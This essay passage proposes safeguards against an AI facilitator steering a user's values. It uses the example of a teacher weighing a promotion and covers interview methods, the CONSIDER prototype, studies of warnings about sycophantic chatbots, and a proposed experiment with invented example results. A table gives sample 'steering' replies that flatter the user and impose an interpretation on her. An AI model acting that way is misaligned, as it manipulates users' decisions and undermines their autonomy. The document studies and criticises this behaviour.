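The app opens with an empty text box and no greeting. The teacher writes for five minutes about what draws her to each option, says which she would choose today, and rates how sure she is from 0 to 100. This step adapts Orne's rule that witnesses should describe what they remember before anyone hypnotises them. The app dates the text and hides it from the model until the session ends, so that a stray remark can't create an expectation that guides the model's questions.

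One drawback is that she will have to repeat herself, because the AI starts with no information. Another is that writing about values can change them, so the views she records in the baseline after five minutes of writing may already differ from those she held that morning.

She then reads a consent notice: "Talking about what you value can change it. You may leave with a value you did not have when you arrived, and it may feel as though you always had it." She can continue or take a worksheet instead. The notice adapts the rule that psychologists must explain the risks of techniques that are not well established. It comes after the baseline so that it can't influence what she writes there. However, the notice may lead some people to doubt values they have held for years.

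### Asking without suggesting

The AI begins with an open question, such as "What has been going through your mind about the job?", and bases its follow-up questions on her own words. The NICHD interviews with children use the same method. Since a follow-up can still favour one of the things she mentioned, the AI names them all, lets her choose where to start, and then returns to the others. These conversations are slow, and some people will run out of things to say.

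The AI offers no list of values until the user has named some of their own. Any list it then offers covers the whole of Schwartz's circle of values in random order, and the app marks anything the user picks from it as coming from the list. People who interview children similarly leave multiple-choice questions until late. This rule is hardest on users who struggle to put what they care about into words, because they would benefit most from early examples.

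The AI also doesn't praise particular answers. It can thank her for her effort at fixed points and acknowledge distress, as interviewers do under the revised NICHD protocol. Some users will find this cold and may prefer a chatbot that flatters them. Because a model may praise people despite instructions not to, a second model could check each draft reply and reject any that evaluates her answer or introduces a value she hasn't mentioned. That would slow the conversation, and the second model may miss the same problems the first model missed.

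Once the teacher has given her own reasons, the AI can add considerations she has missed. It offers the same number for each option, in equal detail, and asks the same number of follow-up questions about each. Patient decision aids follow similar rules. The app, not the model, randomizes the order of the options. Suppose that whichever option comes first gains two points on a 100-point scale. A fixed order would push everyone two points toward the same option, while a random order would push about half the users toward each. The average would then be unbiased, but the order would still shift the teacher's own rating by two points.

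As in neutral motivational interviewing, giving both sides equal attention can make a one-sided choice look closer than it is. The AI should therefore be free to say that it has run out of considerations on one side.

### Who writes the summary

The teacher writes her own summary before she sees the AI's. This safeguard comes from interviews in which a witness gives her whole account before the interviewer fills any gaps. Writing the summary takes effort when the teacher is most tired, and some people will write very little.

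The AI then offers several rival summaries of equal length, each consistent with what she said. This adapts the British Psychological Society's advice that therapists stay open to several explanations of a recovered memory. She can edit the summaries, combine them or reject them all. The drawback is that she may leave less certain than she would like, or choose the most flattering summary.

Each statement in these summaries has a label showing whether she or the AI raised the idea first. The app can usually determine this by searching the transcript, although it may miss an idea that the AI implied without naming. The labels would be one way to apply "Transparency of Mediation", one of five design principles that Kim and colleagues propose for AI journaling tools. After examining six widely used journaling apps and how users responded to them, they concluded that too much automation can erode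 people's ability to interpret their own experience.

About a week later, the teacher answers the baseline questions again before the app shows her anything from the session. The app then shows her the two sets of answers side by side and asks whether to save anything to her profile. This safeguard comes more from experimenters, who retest people after a delay, than from clinicians. It should catch shifts that fade quickly, like the one Rahman and colleagues found with chatbots that were told not to recommend anything. It won't catch a lasting value that she adopted during the session, and the school may want an answer before the week is up.

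### One conversation, two versions

The table gives the teacher the same messages in both versions, so that only the replies differ.

| What the teacher writes | Steering reply | Corrected reply |
|---|---|---|
| She has an offer to become deputy head and can't decide. | "Congratulations! People often weigh influence, income and time with pupils. Which matters most to you?" | "What has been going through your mind about it?" |
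| She would have more say in how the school is run, but would probably miss her classes. | "It's admirable to want to make a difference on a larger scale. What would you change first?" | "You mentioned having more say and missing your classes. Where would you like to start?" |
| With having more say. Last year the school dropped a reading scheme without asking the teachers. | "So you have a vision for the school and need the authority to carry it out." | "Tell me more about what happened with the reading scheme." |
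| She was furious, because her weakest readers lost the one lesson they enjoyed. | "That passion is exactly what makes a good leader." | "Thank you for explaining that. You also mentioned missing your classes. Tell me about that." |

The remark about the weakest readers could reflect a wish to lead or a wish to protect particular children. In the steering reply, the facilitator chooses one interpretation for her, and she may not notice. The corrected reply leaves the question open but still influences her, since a different facilitator might have spent longer on her anger.

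In the corrected version she then writes her own summary: "I want someone to ask us before they change things that matter to the kids. I'm not sure I have to be deputy head for that." The AI responds with three readings:

- You want authority over how the school is run, and the reading scheme shows why.
- You want to protect your weakest readers, and authority is one way to do it.
- You want the school to consult its teachers, whoever is deputy head.

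If the last one fits best, she could ask the head for a role in planning the curriculum and keep all her classes. That option never came up in the steering conversation. The corrected version is better, but not because it leads away from the promotion. She might choose the first reading and still think it was right a week later.

### What does not carry over

Outside evidence is the best check on a recovered memory, but it is a weaker check on a value. It can show whether the teacher held the value before the session, but not that a new value is a mistake.

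Therapy also has a protection that nobody designed, which is that there are many therapists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 counsellors each push clients towards or away from promotion, typically by 0.2 standard deviations, and that these pushes are independent and average out to zero. The average push across all their clients would typically be only about

0.2 / √1000 ≈ 0.006

A single chatbot with the same bias pushes all its users in the same direction. If half of them would otherwise have accepted a promotion, and their inclinations follow a bell curve, about 58% now would, which is about 79,000 extra acceptances per million users. Many real counsellors share a training and a culture, which makes them less varied, but they still vary more than copies of one model.

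A developer who finds a bias in a chatbot can also correct it for every user at once. Human interviewers each need separate feedback, and they go back to asking leading questions within months once nobody checks their work. A correction to a chatbot may not carry over to the next version of the model, so each version needs its own test.

### The case for an AI that argues

Some philosophers and designers think a facilitator that avoids influence is aiming at the wrong thing. They want an AI that challenges people.

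Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, present CONSIDER, a prototype for divisive questions such as abortion and immigration. They draw on the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who gave three reasons to engage with opposing views: the other side may be right, it may be partly right, and even if it is wrong, answering it helps people understand their own position. Mill thought that without such challenge, a belief becomes "dead dogma" held out of habit.

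A session with CONSIDER has five stages:

1. The user chooses a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular act in a war was justified.
2. An AI asks for the user's core belief in their own words, the reasons for it and how strongly they hold it. It then writes a summary for the user to confirm or correct.
3. A separate AI uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, with core values and commitments that the opponent won't give up.
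4. Another AI argues from that profile. It also asks questions and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about which values come first.
5. Further AIs analyse the transcript, including where the sides agreed and how strongly values such as fairness and autonomy featured.

Fixing the opponent's profile in advance is a good safeguard against sycophancy. If the same AI both listened and argued, its objections might gradually shift towards whatever the user found comfortable.

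CONSIDER aims to clarify people's values, not to bring their views closer together. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues criticise tools that count a move towards the middle of a scale as success. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on immigration after talking to an AI may have reconsidered, or may have been tired or deferential, and the score would be the same in each case.

Advocates of AI moral advisers also want them to challenge users. According to Hohnen-Ford and colleagues' summary of the debate, Landes and colleagues (2025) favour AI that develops people's own moral reasoning through Socratic questioning over AI that acts as an authority. Leuenberger (2025) worries that an adviser personalised to someone's existing commitments leaves little room for moral growth, and prefers one that exposes people to competing views.

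Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, defends personalised advisers. Such an adviser would model both the user as she is and the person she wants to become, and give advice aimed at narrowing the gap. But people's aspirations change, and it is hard to decide whether the adviser should follow each change or hold the user to the values she started with. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem.

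The teacher's chatbot could fail in both ways. If it bases its advice on her new enthusiasm for leadership, it may be relying on a value it helped create. If it holds her to the baseline, it treats every real change of mind as a lapse. Lang proposes that the AI reason with her. It should point out where her stated values, aspirations and conduct don't match, and not accept a radical change without an equally strong justification.

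Lang also doubts that even a Socratic AI could be open to all values, because something has to determine which questions it asks. This is a serious objection to the session proposed here. Saying "Tell me more about the reading scheme" is a choice, and so is assuming that the teacher should work out what she wants before she asks what her school needs.

The objection is right that no facilitator is perfectly neutral, but some influence people more than others. An AI that praises one wish and ignores the other is less neutral than one that asks about both, and an experiment can measure the difference. A facilitator can aim to reduce steering without claiming to have no point of view.

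An AI can also challenge the teacher while keeping most of the safeguards, if it waits until she has written her summary. She could then ask for an argument. One AI would argue against the option she prefers and another against the alternative, each working from a fixed profile. She would know that both were arguing. If she rated her priorities before and after, she could see what the argument changed, which she can't do when the persuasion is spread across a conversation that seems sympathetic.

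Equal challenge isn't always appropriate. If the teacher is wrong about what deputy heads do, the AI should correct her, and if someone says that humiliating a colleague matters most to them, it should object. Neutrality makes most sense when someone is choosing between decent options, as the teacher is.

Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026, but there has been no trial with ordinary users. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues list several risks, including that people may argue to win, become more entrenched or come to prefer arguing with a machine. They also warn of "belief offloading", in which people let the AI put their values into words and gradually adopt its vocabulary. This risk is greatest when the AI summarises the user's position, and they describe asking the user to confirm the summary as only a partial check. The experiments on choice blindness support that caution.

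In the last stage, one of the AIs assesses the user's "epistemic humility", including how far they acknowledged uncertainty. This creates another problem, because users who see the result may learn to sound less certain, much as they would if the AI had praised them for doing so.

### Telling people about the bias

A developer might hope to avoid all this work by telling people the AI is biased. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested that idea on 2,610 people. Each discussed a real conflict from their life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first said only that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to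 relationships and well-being.

The banner that said only "AI" made no detectable difference. The two stronger warnings reduced people's trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people thought it slightly less objective. But they felt just as understood as people who saw no warning, and they were about as sure they were in the right and about as willing to repair the relationship.

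The study doesn't rule out a small benefit from the warnings. The researchers had decided in advance that effects below 0.15 standard deviations were too small to matter. The stronger warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09, but the margins of error reach 0.19 and 0.20, above that threshold. The study also can't show what share of the chatbot's influence remained after the warnings, because all the participants talked to the same sycophantic chatbot and no comparison group talked to a balanced one.

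Telling people about an AI's values had a more promising result in a different task. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote two short texts with AI autocomplete. Some first saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international values survey, on subjects such as religion and the importance of work.

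| What people saw before writing | Share of the final text that came from the AI |
|---|---|
| No chart | 36% |
| The chart, before any questions about their own values | 24% |

Two other groups answered the values questions before they saw the chart, and one of these groups also saw their own answers beside the AI's. Neither group relied on the AI significantly less than people who saw no chart. Averaged across all three groups that saw the chart, reliance was 20% lower. Gao and colleagues had expected that showing people their own values beside the AI's would help most, but it had no added benefit.

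The evidence is weaker than these percentages make it look. The statistical test appears to have counted each person's two texts as independent, which makes a result seem more certain than it is. Most of the AI's suggestions were also neutral about the values on the chart, so the chart may have worked as a general reminder to write for oneself. People could also use fewer of an AI's words without keeping their own priorities, and the study did not set out to test whether they kept them.

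A facilitator should still disclose what its developer knows. Before the conversation, the app could tell the teacher that people gave more weight to personal success after talking to similar chatbots. She has a right to know this, and it is more specific than a warning that AI can be biased. But she might overcorrect and dismiss a real ambition, and on the present evidence disclosure can't replace changes to how the AI behaves. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a more interview-like style, with the AI asking questions to help people reason instead of immediately validating them.

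### What developers' own rules say

The companies behind the main chatbots have published rules about users' autonomy. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) tells Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, to be wary of promoting its own views, and to respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning. One reason the company gives is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

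Anthropic also suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message and treating the reply as a policy for all of them. It discusses this exercise mostly for dangerous requests, but it suits the teacher's case well. If 1,000 teachers ask what to weigh and the reply always lists influence first, that order acts as a policy on promotion for all of them.

The rules are less clear about influence that nobody intends. Anthropic considers it a warning sign of manipulation if Claude tries to influence someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. The teacher's chatbot may have nothing to disclose, because it was only trying to be encouraging. Companies that build products on Claude can also switch off some defaults, such as balanced perspectives on controversial topics in a debate practice app.

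The rules also don't require complete neutrality. Anthropic considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, though Claude may openly decline to give an opinion. If the teacher asks directly whether she should take the job, Claude could say that it would rather not influence her, but it shouldn't pretend that the question has no answer.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (*Introducing the Model Spec*). A later version, described in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says that models should help people make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". That phrase doesn't cover steering without an agenda. *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that OpenAI doesn't want models to choose which instructions to follow based on OpenAI's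 own view of what is good for society, because the company would then be judging morality on a very broad scale.

OpenAI revised the document again on October 29, 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements, the new version has five central values, including human agency, and adds guidance on memory and personalisation. On the same day, OpenAI changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce "overly flattering language" for people on the free and cheapest plans and those who had not signed in. The main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change.

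These documents state what the companies want, but a model can fall short of that. In the thinking-partner experiment, neutral instructions did not prevent the shift, so a developer has to test a facilitator on people to find out whether it steers them.

### A test with opposite hypotheses

Robert Rosenthal gave student experimenters opposite expectations about the same photographs and compared the ratings they obtained. A similar test would work for an AI facilitator:

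1. Recruit people with a real decision ahead of them, for example teachers who are considering promotion. Each writes a baseline and divides 100 points between having influence over the school and having close contact with pupils.
2. Assign them at random to three groups. In two of them, the AI's hidden instructions include a note about the person. One note says that she mainly values influence, and the other that she mainly values contact with pupils. The third group uses a worksheet without AI.
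3. Run the sessions. The instructions never tell the AI to persuade anyone.
4. Have everyone divide the 100 points again, on a separate page that the AI can't see.
5. Ask what they thought the facilitator expected of them.
6. Repeat the points question two weeks later.
7. Show everyone a summary of their own answers to approve, with one statement reversed for a random half of them.
8. Explain everything, including the false note and the reversed statement, and give people back their baselines.

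The researchers invent the notes without knowing anything about the participants. A note will sometimes be true by luck, but random assignment should give the two groups much the same mix of people before the sessions. If the groups' priorities then differ by more than chance would produce, the notes caused the difference.

The number of people needed depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. For two groups, a standard approximation is

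n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. For d = 0.4,

n = 2 × 7.84 / 0.16 = 98

Smaller effects require far more people. For d = 0.15, the formula gives about 697 per group, and Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 per group to detect an effect of that size. Adjusting for people's baseline answers reduces the number needed. If baseline and final answers correlate at 0.7, the requirement for d = 0.4 falls from 98 per group to about 50, because 98 × (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 50.

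### A worked example

The results in this example are invented. Each group has 98 people, the standard deviation is 20 points, and everyone returns after two weeks. The table shows the average influence scores.

| Group | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with the "influence" note | 50 | 58 | 55 |
| AI with the "contact" note | 50 | 50 | 52 |
| Worksheet, no AI | 50 | 52 | 52 |

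Straight after the session, the two AI groups differ by 8 points, or 0.4 standard deviations. The margin of error, without adjusting for the baseline, is

1.96 × 20 × √(2/98) ≈ 5.6

so the true difference is probably between about 2 and 14 points. The facilitator steered people, because a note with no information in it changed what they said they valued.

After two weeks the difference is 3 points, which could be chance. A remaining difference of 8 points would also fit the data, so the result doesn't show that the influence has disappeared. Real studies also lose people between sessions. If a fifth don't return, the researchers need to start with about 123 people per group to finish with 98.

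The worksheet group also helps show whether the AI pushes people in one direction regardless of its note. The two AI groups average 54 points straight after the session, compared with 52 for the worksheet group. That would suggest a slight push towards influence, but the margin of error is almost 5 points, so the study is much too small to confirm it.

The question about expectations can show how the steering happened. If most people in the "influence" group say the facilitator seemed to expect ambition, they picked up a cue. If they have no idea what it expected but their priorities still moved, the influence is harder to guard against. The researchers could also show the AI's questions, without the answers, to people who took no part and ask them to guess which note the AI had. If they guessed correctly for more than about 57% of 200 transcripts, the result would be unlikely to be luck.

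The reversed statement shows how much a participant's approval is worth. Suppose that 95% approve an accurate summary and 50% approve one with a reversed statement. If a summary is equally likely to be either, approval makes it only 66% likely to be accurate:

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 0.66

This check has to come after the last rating, because people who accept a reversed answer may change their views to fit it. The whole test also raises an ethical difficulty, because it deliberately exposes people to a possible bias about a decision that matters to them. The researchers should therefore choose people who don't have to decide for several months.

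### Whether the safeguards help

The example shows that one facilitator steers people, but a developer also wants to know if the safeguards reduce the steering. That takes four groups, with an ordinary chatbot and a safeguarded one each receiving both notes. Suppose the notes produce a difference of 8 points with the ordinary chatbot and 2 points with the safeguarded one. The improvement is 6 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, but it is a difference between two differences and so has more random error. The formula becomes

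n per group = 4 × 7.84 / 0.3² ≈ 348

or about 1,400 people in all. The ordinary chatbot also shows that the test can detect steering when it is there. Without it, a good result for the safeguarded version might only mean that the notes were too weak to affect anything.

A result of zero would not rule out steering. If two groups of 98 finished with identical averages, the margin of error would still be about 0.28 standard deviations, larger than the shift that produced 79,000 extra acceptances per million users in the earlier calculation. A developer who wants to claim that a facilitator hardly steers anyone needs several hundred people per group.

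### What the test misses

The notes are a test of one kind of influence, the effect of the AI's expectations. A facilitator could ignore its note and still favour whichever consideration it mentions first. To test that, the researchers would have to vary the order of considerations instead of the note. They could vary praise in the same way.

Averages can also hide individual effects. If a note makes half the participants more ambitious and provokes the other half into resisting, the group average may not change. Comparing the spread of answers in each group would reveal some of this. A single session also doesn't show what happens to someone who talks to the same chatbot every day for a year.

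The most important thing the test can miss is a bias that all the facilitators share. If the model adds 5 points for influence whatever its note says, it adds them in both AI groups, and the comparison between the notes removes them:

(58 + 5) − (50 + 5) = 8

Comparison with the worksheet group can reveal such a bias only if the worksheet doesn't have the same one. But whoever wrote the worksheet may come from the same culture as most of the model's training text, and may also assume that a career should progress or that people should start from what they want for themselves.

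The remedy is to compare facilitators that differ as much as possible. These could include chatbots from developers in several countries, human counsellors with contrasting values, and worksheets by people who disagree about what makes a good life. Each one needs its own large group of participants. If people reach similar conclusions with all of the facilitators, they probably aren't being steered much by any one relative to the others. But the facilitators might all share an assumption that a competent facilitator from another tradition would question, and only a trial that included such a facilitator could show whether the assumption affected people's conclusions.
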